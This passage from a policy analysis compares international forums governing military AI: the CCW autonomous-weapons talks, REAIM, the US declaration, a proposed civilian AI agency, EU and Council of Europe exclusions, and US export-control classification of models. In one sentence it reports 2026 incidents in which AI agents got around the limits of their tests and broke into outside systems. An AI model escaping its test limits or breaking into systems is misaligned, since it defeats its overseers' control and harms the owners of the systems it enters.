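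That last precaution is one of the few places where the draft addresses how an AI model works. It would stop a weapon from changing its own mission through learning. It would not prevent an army from installing a new version of the model between missions, but in another paragraph the draft calls for states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon chooses and attacks targets, which could well include a model update.

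The overarching requirement is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase is vague, partly because governments want different things from it. Russia accepts human control but says each state should choose its form. Reuters reported that the United States sought flexibility on human judgment. Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control do not require constant direct control at every stage of a weapon's use. The chair later explained that the adopted elements require control and human judgement and include measures for exercising them.

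Lawyers disagree about when that judgement has to happen. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful, and that they can do so only before they activate the weapon, because afterwards it selects targets on its own. On this view, they must be satisfied in advance that every strike it might carry out would be lawful, which would mean tight limits on where and for how long it operates.

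Sari counters that the duty to verify a target concerns a particular object. A commander may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the vehicle in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. If the weapon selects its own target, it has to do the part of the checking that can only happen after launch.

Both views require the army to know how the machine will behave. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that a commander without that knowledge cannot approve every possible strike. Sari would let a machine take over a checking task only if its operator can predict how it will perform and afterwards account for what it did. For a large commercial model, much of that knowledge comes from tests by the company that trained it.

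### The cuts of September 2026

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* says that some participants at a meeting in early 2026 complained that the draft no longer included language on predictability, reliability and traceability, which would have required states to obtain such knowledge. By June the draft included that language again, along with explainability. ICRC (2026), the Red Cross committee's working paper for the final session, welcomed the requirement. It said that the requirement and the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate together put into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

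The negotiators then removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the final version, along with references to design and development and one to ethical considerations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames certain states for the removals, including Russia and the United States. Austria, which took part in the talks, gave a similar account at a preparatory meeting a week later, without naming anyone. In the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the Austrian delegate complained about the deletion of important paragraphs and about fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute.

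For general-purpose models, these cuts matter more than the long argument about verbs. The December 2025 draft required states to take the prohibitions and precautions into account in the "design, development, and use" of autonomous weapons. An army that wanted to put a commercial model in a weapon might have had to ask how the company built it. Reliability and explainability also depend heavily on the model. Without those words, a state can more easily answer a question about the model by citing operator training.

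The chair said the agreed elements include measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, and that states must be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. The elements also refer to legal reviews of weapons. A reviewer assessing a drone with a commercial model on board will probably want the developer's test results. But the army would be asking for them as a customer, and the developer could refuse and lose the sale.

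Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report should require anyone to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. This understanding does not bind other states, though governments with arms or AI industries to protect may well agree with it.

### The review conference and the First Committee

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Human Rights Watch reported that by September, 76 states had declared support for negotiating a binding instrument, including 70 parties to the convention. That is a majority of the parties, but short of consensus. Khaama Press reported that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed treaty negotiations.

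Russian objections to procedure led to the cancellation of several formal meetings during the week, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and delegates reached their compromise after 4 a.m. on the final Saturday. They never got to review how states apply the convention, although this is one purpose of a review conference.

The expert group's new two-year mandate also requires it to recommend a legal form for the instrument, according to Anews. The conference's president expected the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

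The group could use these two years to restore design and development to the characterization, which leaves room for later changes. But any party can block a change, and the states that wanted the words removed in September have no obvious reason to want them back. The mandate still concerns lethal autonomous weapons, so states would object that a proposal to add decision support belongs elsewhere.

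The General Assembly has put pressure on the CCW. In October 2026 its First Committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons, which the International Committee of the Red Cross described as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The CCW has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of those states are outside the convention. They can observe and speak in Geneva, as Nigeria did in September, but they cannot take part in decisions there or block them.

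An Assembly resolution could in principle start treaty talks outside the CCW. Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive, and Britain called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the work. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could have a wider scope because its drafters would not be limited to conventional weapons, but the states most advanced in military AI could decline to take part.

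### REAIM: wide scope, shrinking support

REAIM covers military AI in general and does not need to define a weapon. It has produced a text at each of its summits. At The Hague in 2023, governments endorsed a Call to Action, which mostly set out shared concerns and invited states to write national policies. The more specific Blueprint for Action, from Seoul in 2024, called for human control over decisions on nuclear weapons and for keeping AI from helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. Pathways to Action, from the 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, covers what armies and ministries should do day to day and does not mention nuclear weapons.

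About 60 states endorsed each of the first two REAIM texts. In 2026, 35 of the 85 states present signed at first, and more joined later. The United States had supported both earlier texts and China had supported the first, but neither signed in 2026, so the latest text lacks the signatures of the two countries where most frontier developers work. No single state can block a REAIM text, which helps the forum produce detailed ones, but a state that dislikes the result can decline to sign.

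The 2026 REAIM text covers decision-support AI, which the CCW leaves out. Its endorsers want these systems to assist human judgement, not replace it. They also want responsible practice at every stage from early planning through design, development and testing to decommissioning. They mention that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most tasks, might arrive faster than the methods for checking it, and they include loss of control in a list of risks.

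Several of the recommendations would apply to a commercial model if an army followed them. One is that states should link each system to "defined use cases for which they have been tested and validated". Companies sell general-purpose models because customers can use them for tasks that nobody listed beforehand. To follow the recommendation, an army would have to treat summarising intelligence reports and planning supply routes as separate use cases, test the model in each, and stop staff from using it for untested tasks. A developer's general test scores would help but would not be enough.

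REAIM also recommends keeping audit trails and documentation across the whole life cycle, with a way to report incidents. It addresses its recommendations to companies as well as governments, "as applicable". A company that trains a model for the general market could argue that its training falls outside the military domain and that the recommendation does not apply.

The REAIM passages specifically about industry are less demanding. Under them, states should support joint initiatives with companies and universities, including research on robustness and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and make their national industries aware of the REAIM documents. Companies should look at how people and machines interact and design better interfaces, and future hosts should strengthen links with industry. The passages do not commit developers to hand over test results, tell other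 states about military sales or open their training to outside examiners.

REAIM also suggests voluntary measures for building confidence between states. Governments could share their methods for weapons reviews and risk assessments, visit one another's facilities, and arrange ways to communicate in a crisis. Visits might do some good between armies that already trust each other a little, but they would be a poor way to check a model, because seeing a computer run it reveals very little about its training.

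### The US declaration counts the payroll

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. Its definition of military AI is the broadest in this group. Besides weapons, it covers decision-support systems, AI that collects and combines intelligence, and AI used for finance, payroll and recruitment.

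The revised US declaration has ten measures. Among other things, states should carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, train personnel, test systems throughout their life cycles, reduce unintended bias, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Most of these measures concern armed forces and could apply to any complicated equipment.

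Two of the measures apply earlier, during development, and both fit general-purpose models badly. Endorsing states should ensure that military AI has explicit, well-defined uses and that its makers engineer it for them. A model sold for general use meets neither requirement, at least until someone adapts it. States should also ensure that developers use data sources, design procedures and documentation that defence personnel can audit. An army that only buys a subscription can hardly meet that standard if the company trained its model on a large part of the internet and keeps the details secret.

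By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, though China and Russia had not. The endorsers first met in March 2024, but they created no body to check compliance with the measures.

The US declaration's present standing in Washington is uncertain. A political declaration does not bind a later administration, and since 2025 the United States has voted against the UN General Assembly's resolution on military AI and declined to endorse a REAIM text with much the same advice. The defence department has its own policy on autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), that policy does not prohibit developing or using them, despite a number of news reports to the contrary.

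### Research and contact with companies

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) can bring together people who do not otherwise meet, but it has no mandate to make rules. It has a centre on AI, peace and security, and in October 2026 its activities included a forum and an industry framework. According to UNODA, UNIDIR ran four workshops at the CCW session that opened in August, in which delegates applied humanitarian law to realistic scenarios. It has also prepared a field manual with scenarios in the air, on land and at sea.

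This sort of work may suit companies better than treaty negotiations do, because an engineer can explain to diplomats why a model fails in a certain way without having to represent a government. However, UNIDIR cannot require companies to attend, and a company's account of its own model is not an independent test.

### How far back each forum reaches

The next table compares the CCW's agreed elements with the REAIM text of 2026 and the US declaration. "Covered" means only that the text addresses the subject. None of these forums can require a government or company to prove anything.

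| Subject | CCW elements | REAIM, 2026 | US declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Covered if it can find and attack targets without further human intervention | Covered | Covered |
| Decision support | Outside while a human selects the target | Covered by name | Covered by name |
| Intelligence | Outside, unless it is a function of the weapon | Covered in general terms | Covered by name |
| Cyber operations | Probably outside, since the treaty concerns conventional weapons | Covered in general terms; the text discusses cyber threats to military AI, not attacks that use AI | Probably covered, as a military capability |
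| Logistics | Outside | Covered in general terms | Covered by the broad definition |
| Model training | No direct reach; a weapons review may raise questions about it | Covered if it is development for the military domain | Covered if it is development of a military capability, with data that defence staff can audit |

The claim that these forums govern uses and not models is largely true of the CCW, but only because governments decided in the last days of the talks to drop design and development from their draft. They also agreed on a capability test, which covers what a system can do as well as how someone uses it. A model alone does not meet this test, because the capability must belong to the complete weapon.

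REAIM and the US declaration both cover the development of military AI, and the US text extends to the data. If a defence ministry commissions a model and pays for its training, these texts apply to the training from the start. They do not cover the training of a model that a company builds for general use and an army later adopts, because the development was not military when it took place. This leaves a gap for commercial models, which are the ones armies have lately been buying.

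An army can close part of this gap when it buys a system. During the March 2026 session of the CCW talks, the Stockholm institute SIPRI and Canada's defence department held a side-event briefing on responsible procurement, according to UNODA. SIPRI describes procurement as the phase when armies specify how people and machines will work together, conduct legal reviews and carry out checks. A ministry could then make the contract conditional on access to the developer's test results and training records.

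This would work only if the records existed. A developer that signs its first military contract a year after training a model cannot document choices it didn't record at the time, so it would have to keep such records for every model it might later sell to an army. None of the military forums can require a company with no military customers to keep them.

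## What a civilian frontier AI agency would cover

A civilian agency could make developers keep the records that the military forums cannot require. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the fullest design for such an agency, the International AI Organization (IAIO). Under this scheme, governments would supervise what a company does before it sells a model, including training and safety tests. The proposal contains two answers to whether the scheme would still apply to a model after an army has bought it, depending on the meaning of "civilian".

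### Certifying states instead of companies

The IAIO would certify states rather than license companies. It would work out minimum standards with national regulators, and each member state would write them into its own law. Before certifying a state, the IAIO would check that the state had adopted the standards and could enforce them.

Civil aviation is the model for this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well states supervise their airlines and publishes the results, but leaves enforcement to governments. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related policies. A government that wants its airlines to fly to those markets has a good reason to meet the standards.

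For AI, the penalty would be a loss of trade. Certified states would refuse to import goods if any AI in the supply chain came from an uncertified state, and they could also stop selling that state advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade rules a condition of certification. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political effort that each government hopes another will make. If the penalty were a condition of certification, a government would instead need to make an effort to avoid imposing it. The arrangement depends on the largest markets taking part, and if one left, others might follow. Customs officers would also find software harder to stop than aircraft parts.

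Trager and colleagues outline three kinds of licence that states would issue. A developer would need one licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ operations, and another for the company. Any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third. Before training, the company would tell its national regulator about its methods, data and hardware, and the company or outside testers would assess the risks. Data centres would turn away unlicensed customers and report customers who trained frontier models or used them for high-risk purposes. Much of this information would also be useful in a weapons review.

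National regulators, however, would hold most of the information about companies' models. Trager and colleagues proposed leaving the inspection of leading companies to national regulators because they worried that international inspectors might learn trade secrets and pass them on. Smaller states could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on their behalf. If a military forum asked the IAIO for a model's test results, the IAIO might not have them. The forum would then have to ask the developer's home government, whose own army might be using the model.

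### Why they would start with civilian AI

Trager and colleagues put civilian AI first mainly because private companies lead the field. They cited estimates that US companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, against about $3 billion from the US government. They also expected the serious risks to appear first in the private sector. Leading states were already discussing domestic rules for civilian AI and could copy models from other industries, while arms control is slow and often fails. They also saw civilian regulation as a way to test monitoring methods that might later work on armies. They still called regulation of military AI urgent and wanted states to pursue it in parallel.

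Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade and have just extended the talks by two years, so Trager and colleagues' judgement of arms control has held up well. But civilian regulation has also been slow. They wanted states to agree on the structure of the new regime within six months of a summit, noting that 52 governments negotiated the civil aviation treaty in about a month in 1944. Governments have held several AI summits since 2023 without creating anything like the IAIO they proposed.

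The forecast about risks looks roughly right so far. The incidents that most alarmed governments in 2026 began at companies, when AI agents got around the limits of their tests and broke into outside systems. But by then, a commercial model had also been used in the air campaign against Iran.

The private sector's lead also makes the civilian–military boundary hard to draw. Armies buy from these companies because their models are the best available. Trager and colleagues see an advantage in this, since most military technology is built on civilian technology and civilian rules could indirectly make military AI safer. That is plausible for faults that every customer wants fixed, such as fabricated facts, but less plausible for restrictions that an army wants removed. A civilian agency that required limits like Anthropic's could expect the same resistance that Anthropic met from the US defence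 department.

### Two tests of what is civilian

Trager and colleagues count all AI as civilian unless a state has it built under its "direct authority" for a sensitive purpose such as military or intelligence work. This definition depends partly on who has the AI built. Yet in the same introduction they base the distinction between civilian and military AI on the "application context of the technology", which depends on how the AI is used.

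The two tests conflict when a military buys a commercial model. Anthropic built Claude as a commercial product, so under the builder test Claude stays civilian whoever buys it. Under the use test, Claude was military AI when US Central Command used it in the Iran campaign. The next table applies both tests to other cases.

| Case | Builder test | Use test |
|---|---|---|
| A company's model in a hospital | Civilian | Civilian |
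| The same model, unchanged, in an army's planning staff | Civilian | Military |
| A version the company tunes for a defence ministry under contract | Unclear; a contract may or may not amount to "direct authority" | Military |
| A model a defence ministry trains for itself | Military | Military |
| The ministry's model, later lent to hospitals | Military | Civilian |
| A model a state laboratory trains for schools | Civilian, because the purpose is not sensitive | Civilian |

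Companies already tune models for armed forces, so it matters whether a defence contract counts as direct authority. If it does, a company could take a model outside the agency's jurisdiction by signing one. If it does not, the agency would be responsible for a tuned version whose training data may be classified.

A government that disliked the licensing rules could also exploit the builder test by moving its leading AI project into the defence ministry. The staff, computers and model might stay the same, but the project would no longer count as civilian. The state could even keep its certificate, since the IAIO would be certifying only its supervision of civilian AI.

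The use test is hard to apply during training, when there is often no use to examine and a regulator would have to guess who the customers will be. After release, a popular model has many uses, and the test would produce different results for different customers.

Drafters could apply each test to a different stage. The builder test would determine who supervises training, evaluation and release, while the use test would determine who is responsible for a particular deployment. Claude's training would remain under the civilian agency even after Central Command began using the model, while the air campaign would remain outside the agency's jurisdiction. This division would fit the licensing scheme fairly well, because the licences mostly cover training runs, companies and data centres. Drafters could instead drop the civilian–military line, as some proposals do, or sort models with technical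 lists, as export-control officials sort goods.

### How the aviation treaty treats military aircraft

ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, classifies aircraft by how they are used. Under Article 3, the convention applies to civil aircraft and not to "state aircraft", which covers those used in military, customs and police services. If an air force takes over an airliner to carry troops, the airliner becomes a state aircraft, even though its design and manufacturer have not changed. It can become a civil aircraft again when it returns to the airline.

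The aviation rule works because each aircraft does one job at a time, and officials can usually find out which. An AI model can serve a nurse and an artillery officer at the same time, so the rule would have to sort copies or customer accounts instead of whole models. A copy on a classified military network would be easy to sort, but an officer's account on the ordinary commercial service would be harder, especially if the officer also used it for personal tasks.

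The aviation category also includes police and customs services, not just the armed forces. An AI agency that copied it would have no jurisdiction over police and customs work, including some of the uses of AI that civil-liberties groups worry about most. Trager and colleagues' phrase "sensitive purposes such as" the military or intelligence services doesn't make clear whether policing counts.

Article 3 of ICAO's treaty excludes state aircraft, such as fighter jets. But it still requires governments to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they make rules for state aircraft.

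An AI treaty could include a similar promise. It might leave military models to national governments but require those governments to have due regard for civilian networks and for other users of the same model. The duty could apply if an army tested an AI agent on the open internet, or if a defence ministry pressed a developer to weaken a safeguard in a version that civilians also use. "Due regard" is vague, and each government would be the first judge of its own conduct. Still, the duty would give a civilian agency grounds to complain without claiming authority over the military system.

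### A civilian body rules on a missile

After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, ICAO's members added a stricter rule to the aviation treaty. Article 3 bis, adopted the following year, requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

The case of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was the first full test of the rule. A Russian-made missile brought the aircraft down over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia in March 2022 before the ICAO Council, a body of 36 member states. The Council first decided that it had jurisdiction, according to the Australian Minister for Foreign Affairs' *ICAO Council Decision on Jurisdiction in MH17 legal proceedings*.

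On 12 May 2025 the ICAO Council voted that Russia had failed to uphold its obligations. ICAO (2025) called this the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between member states. The UK Government (2025) reported "a clear majority" for the finding. The Council issued its written decision on 30 June.

The ICAO Council, a civil aviation body, could rule on a missile launch because Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention prohibits the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. It did not need authority over Russia's missile systems. An AI treaty could also define violations by their target, for example by prohibiting attacks on hospitals' computer systems whatever model the attacker uses. A civilian agency could then examine a military act without first deciding whether the model was civilian or military. It would still need evidence of who carried out the attack, which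 is often difficult to establish in cyberspace.

Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025 and, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), asked it to declare the decision null and void. Russia relies mainly on Article 89 of the Chicago Convention, under which the treaty does not affect the "freedom of action" of the states concerned in case of war. It calls Article 89 a "military exclusion clause" and concludes that the Council should have dismissed the case. It also disputes the Council's treatment of the evidence and the attribution of the attack to Russia.

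*Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (Pezzano, 2026) reported that the Council had read Article 89 more narrowly. In the Council's view, a state does not breach Article 3 bis if it uses force in accordance with the UN Charter or conducts operations in armed conflict that comply with humanitarian law. This made the civil rule depend partly on the law of war. A council of aviation delegates may therefore need to judge whether an attack was lawful before it can find a breach.

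Pezzano argues that a state that starts a war of aggression cannot use that war to escape its treaty duties. He concedes that the argument would be hard to apply to MH17. The UN General Assembly condemned Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as aggression, but there is no equally authoritative finding about the fighting in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

The Court can reverse the Council, and its judgment will be final. Foysal (2025), in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, expects it to re-examine both the facts and the law, which it has not done in any earlier appeal from ICAO. Those appeals concerned only preliminary objections, which the Council had decided without giving reasons. Russia did not take part in the final phase before the Council and now objects that the Council relied on investigations in which the Netherlands had participated. The appeal was still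 pending when Pezzano wrote in March 2026.

The dispute shows that an AI treaty needs two separate clauses. In the Chicago Convention, Article 3 excludes state aircraft, including military ones, at all times, while Article 89 frees states from the treaty's limits during war or a declared national emergency. Proposals for civilian AI agencies usually address whether to exclude military systems. They also need to settle whether a company's safety duties continue when its home state goes to war, because a government might otherwise claim that those duties have lapsed.

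The Council voted nearly eleven years after the attack, although the Netherlands and Australia brought their claim only in 2022. After a delay that long, a developer might no longer have a working copy of the model in question.

### Military exclusions in two European texts

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which is binding law, deals with mixed use more explicitly than Trager and colleagues do. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems to the extent that they are marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private contractor.

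Recital 24, a passage in the Act's preamble that helps courts interpret it, covers AI systems that cross between military and civilian use. A company that markets a system for both purposes must comply with the Act, but an army's use of that system for military purposes falls outside it. An army's military use of a system sold only for civilian purposes also falls outside. If the police or an aid agency take over a system built for an army, the Act applies to their use, and they must make sure the system complies.

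When a model serves both a hospital and an army, the Act therefore holds the company responsible for the product it puts on the market and leaves the army's use to other law. A civilian frontier agency could divide responsibility the same way without deciding whether the model as a whole is civilian.

The AI Act also separates models, such as Claude, from the systems built with them, such as chatbots or programs that rank targets. Companies that place the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the example threshold in the IAIO proposal.

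The military exclusion in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act mentions only systems, while the exemption for scientific research in the same article mentions both systems and models. This suggests that a company cannot escape its duties for a general-purpose model just because an army is among its customers. A model supplied only to a defence ministry is a harder case, because the Act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched and the ministry would probably rely on that.

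The Council of Europe, a separate organisation that deals mainly with human rights and democracy, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Governments need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, though these activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The treaty does not cover matters "relating to national defence" at all.

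The convention's defence exclusion is broader than the EU's because it doesn't require the purpose to be exclusively military. A government could argue that training a commercial model relates to national defence once its army depends on the model. That argument would be strained, but the convention has no equivalent of Recital 24 to rule it out.

The drafters had little choice about excluding national defence, because the Council of Europe's 1949 statute already keeps it outside the organisation's work. If governments place a frontier AI agency inside an existing organisation, the agency may likewise be bound by a limit that nobody chose with AI in mind.

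### The Norwegian–Finnish call

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal for international control of frontier models. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported it, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The supporters included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

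*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

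Støre, a sponsor of the call, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The call itself does not mention the IAEA. Stubb, another sponsor, personally preferred a similar body within the UN but wanted to keep other options open, as DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reported, citing Politico. Støre also hoped that the G7 and G20 would take up the subject, because they are smaller and more focused than the UN.

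DCNews presented the initiative as an attempt to put up barriers against autonomous weapons and cyberattacks. The declaration itself does not mention autonomous weapons, armed forces or military uses of AI. It does demand that AI remain under human direction and control, and that people develop and use it in line with international law. International law includes the rules of war, so one could read that sentence as covering armies, but none of the three requests deals with them.

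The call also does not exclude military AI, unlike the UN resolution that created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The capability threshold would make sense for military models too, because a model that can break into power grids has that ability whether a company or a defence ministry trained it. If the new institution could convene states only over civilian models, a government could avoid a meeting by keeping its most capable model inside the army.

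The comparison with the IAEA doesn't settle what the agency would cover. Trager and colleagues used "IAEA for AI" to mean a body for both civilian and military uses, and contrasted it with the civilian organisation they proposed. They also noted that, under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, the IAEA verifies declarations only from states without nuclear weapons. An AI agency that copied this division would inspect most of the world but exempt the military programmes of a few leading powers. That might help persuade the United States and China to join, but the agency would not inspect some of the models that other governments most want to know about.

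The requests also do not define "deployment". If a developer supplies a new model to an army months before its public release, mandatory testing could be due at either point. With testing at the earlier date, the army's government would learn what it was buying, and other governments might learn this too if the report were shared. The developer and its customer would both have reasons to prefer the later date.

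The call is not legally binding and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. It also sets no thresholds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights organisation, was more critical, arguing that a global agreement would take years and that the EU and the United States could act against leading developers now under existing laws, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He has a point about speed, though the EU's AI Act would still not cover military use of the models.

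The missing military clause probably made the declaration easier to sign. Türkiye's foreign minister endorsed the declaration's call for evaluators to get sufficient access to frontier models. Less than three weeks earlier, the Turkish delegation in Geneva had insisted that the autonomous weapons report created no duty to share source code or training data. A government can hold both positions, since evaluators can learn a lot about a model without seeing its code. But if negotiators draft a statute for the new institution, Türkiye and the other signatories will have to decide whether evaluators keep their access when a model is sold to a military.

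## Export-control lists and US commodity jurisdiction as a way to sort AI

The two tests of "civilian" in the IAIO proposal give different results when an army buys a commercial model. Export-control officials have long dealt with a similar problem, because they have to decide whether a sensor, an engine or a program is a weapon or a dual-use good before a company can send it abroad. They mostly look at the item itself and at how its maker developed it. In the United States, two departments run separate lists, and a procedure called commodity jurisdiction determines which department is responsible for a doubtful item.

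### Two pairs of lists

Forty-two states coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and related goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which was set up in 1996. It has a Munitions List and a separate list of dual-use goods and technologies. The members, which include Russia but not China, change the lists by consensus. Each government then writes them into its own law and decides for itself which exports to license.

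Neither list has an entry for general-purpose AI models as such. The dual-use list also exempts software in the public domain, so even a new entry would probably not cover a model that anyone can download. Unlike the US system, Wassenaar has no official who rules on doubtful items, and two governments can classify the same product differently.

| | Munitions | Dual-use goods |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar list | Munitions List | List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies |
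| US list | US Munitions List | Commerce Control List |
| US regulations | International Traffic in Arms Regulations | Export Administration Regulations |
| Who licenses exports | The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls | The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) |
| If no entry covers the item | The exporter turns to the Commerce list | Most exports need no licence, unless the destination, customer or use requires one |

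Exporters care which department controls their product because State requires a licence for most foreign sales of items on its list, including sales to allies, while Commerce lets them ship many dual-use goods to friendly countries without one.

### How an exporter classifies an item

Section numbers in many older guides are out of date because the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) reorganised the definitions, effective 6 September 2022. According to Lexaris' *22 CFR Part 120*, the order of review is now in section 120.11, jurisdiction requests in 120.12, defence services in 120.32 and "specially designed" in 120.41.

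Under the procedure in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), an exporter starts with the Munitions List, considers the item's general character, finds the right category, and looks for a specific entry that fits. Some entries name a type of equipment, such as fire-control systems, which help to aim weapons. Others are catch-alls for items "specially designed" for military equipment. If both kinds fit, the named entry applies. If neither fits, the exporter moves on to the Commerce list.

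eCFR's *Specially designed* defines the term in two parts, a catch and a release. The catch covers items whose development gave them the properties responsible for a controlled level of performance. It also covers any part, accessory or software for use in or with a defence article, which, read alone, would include almost anything that can be attached to a tank.

The release part removes most of the ordinary things again. A part or piece of software escapes a catch-all if any one of these is true:

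- State has already ruled that it belongs to Commerce.
- It is a basic item such as a screw, washer or spring.
- It has the same function and performance, and an equivalent form, as something in production for a product outside the Munitions List.
- Its maker developed it for both military and non-military products.
- Its maker developed it for general use, with no particular product in mind.

For the last two, the maker needs documents from the time of development, such as design papers, marketing plans or contracts. An AI developer that kept no records would have trouble proving that its model was general-purpose, even if that seemed obvious. The releases also apply only to catch-all entries, so equipment named on the list stays on it regardless of what its maker intended.

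According to a National Law Review article on the reform of the definition, the previous standard was stricter, and even a minimal modification for use in military equipment made an item a defence article. A similar rule for AI would treat a chatbot as military even if a contractor had only trained it to understand some army abbreviations.

### Who decides a doubtful case

eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction* lets an exporter who cannot tell which list applies ask the government to decide. The exporter files Form DS-4076 with the State Department's defence trade directorate, which makes the determination under eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests*. The 2019 text that LegalFix reproduces requires the product's design history, among other details. State consults the Defense and Commerce departments, other agencies and, in appropriate cases, industry, but doesn't need their agreement.

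A commodity jurisdiction ruling identifies which department licenses an item but does not permit its export, according to BIS's *Commodity Jurisdiction*. Commerce can classify goods within its own list, but an exporter who wants a formal ruling on which department has jurisdiction must ask State.

The State Department also handles appeals. Under the version of the rule in FindLaw's *Commodity jurisdiction*, an exporter first asks the deputy assistant secretary for defence trade controls to reconsider, and should receive an answer within 30 days. The assistant secretary for political-military affairs hears any further appeal. Congress has barred courts from reviewing the designation of an item as a defence article, although exporters can still bring constitutional claims. The department must also give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an item from the Munitions List.

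The State Department decides whether a disputed item belongs on its own list or the Commerce Department's. That is tolerable when both departments answer to the same president, but an exporter could reasonably suspect State of favoring its own list.

### A controlled part inside a civilian product

Under section 120.11, a defence article also remains under State's control when a company builds it into a larger product that is not on the Munitions List, and the company needs State's permission to export the whole product. Lawyers call this the see-through rule because officials look through the product to the part inside. Boeing agreed to pay $15 million in 2006 over exports of airliners containing a small motion sensor that manufacturers also used in missiles.

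Engineers can replace the sensor in an airliner, and a company that supplies a targeting model as a separate module can similarly remove the module. But fine-tuning, or further training on specialised data, can change weights throughout a model. The company may then have no distinct military part to remove and would have to go back to an earlier copy.

An international forum that adopted the see-through rule could gain jurisdiction over a hospital product because its developer built it on a model tuned for an army. The rule does not work in reverse, so if an army puts a commercial chip in a missile, identical chips sold elsewhere remain commercial.

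### Three sales of one model

Suppose a US company trains a general-purpose model and sells it unchanged to a foreign army. The model does not match an entry for fire-control systems, because it also has civilian uses such as writing marketing emails. If the army runs it inside a controlled weapon system, the catch part might apply, since the model is then software for use with a defence article. But the company could rely on the release for general-purpose software if its development records support the claim.

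Commerce would then have jurisdiction over the model and would probably treat it as an unlisted item. It could still require a licence for certain buyers, such as Chinese or Russian military intelligence. If the company sold only remote access and kept the weights on its own servers, it could argue that it had exported nothing under Commerce's traditional reading of the rules.

In the second case, the company fine-tunes the model on targeting data so that it finds air-defence radars in satellite images and ranks them for attack. The tuned version might match a named entry for military equipment. If it falls only under a catch-all entry, the releases are less likely to apply, because the company developed it for one military purpose. State would probably control the tuned version, while Commerce would still control the original.

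Much could depend on how well the original model already found the radars. If it did almost as well as the tuned version, the company could argue that the tuned version had the same function and performance as software it already sold for civilian use. Officials would need test results comparing the two models to answer that argument, which they will probably see more often as general models improve.

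In the third case, the company's engineers help a foreign air force connect the unchanged model to its missile batteries. This is probably a "defense service", which includes helping foreign persons design, modify, operate or use defence articles. The missile batteries are defence articles, so the help can qualify regardless of how the model itself is classified. The engineers would need State's approval even if no file crossed a border and the foreign officers were in California.

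Helping the same air force use the model for payroll would probably not count, but teaching its staff to plan air strikes with it might, even if no controlled weapon is involved, because the definition also covers military training of foreign forces. Of the three cases, this one comes closest to a judgment of conduct, since officials look at what the engineers are helping someone do.

### Encryption moved to Commerce

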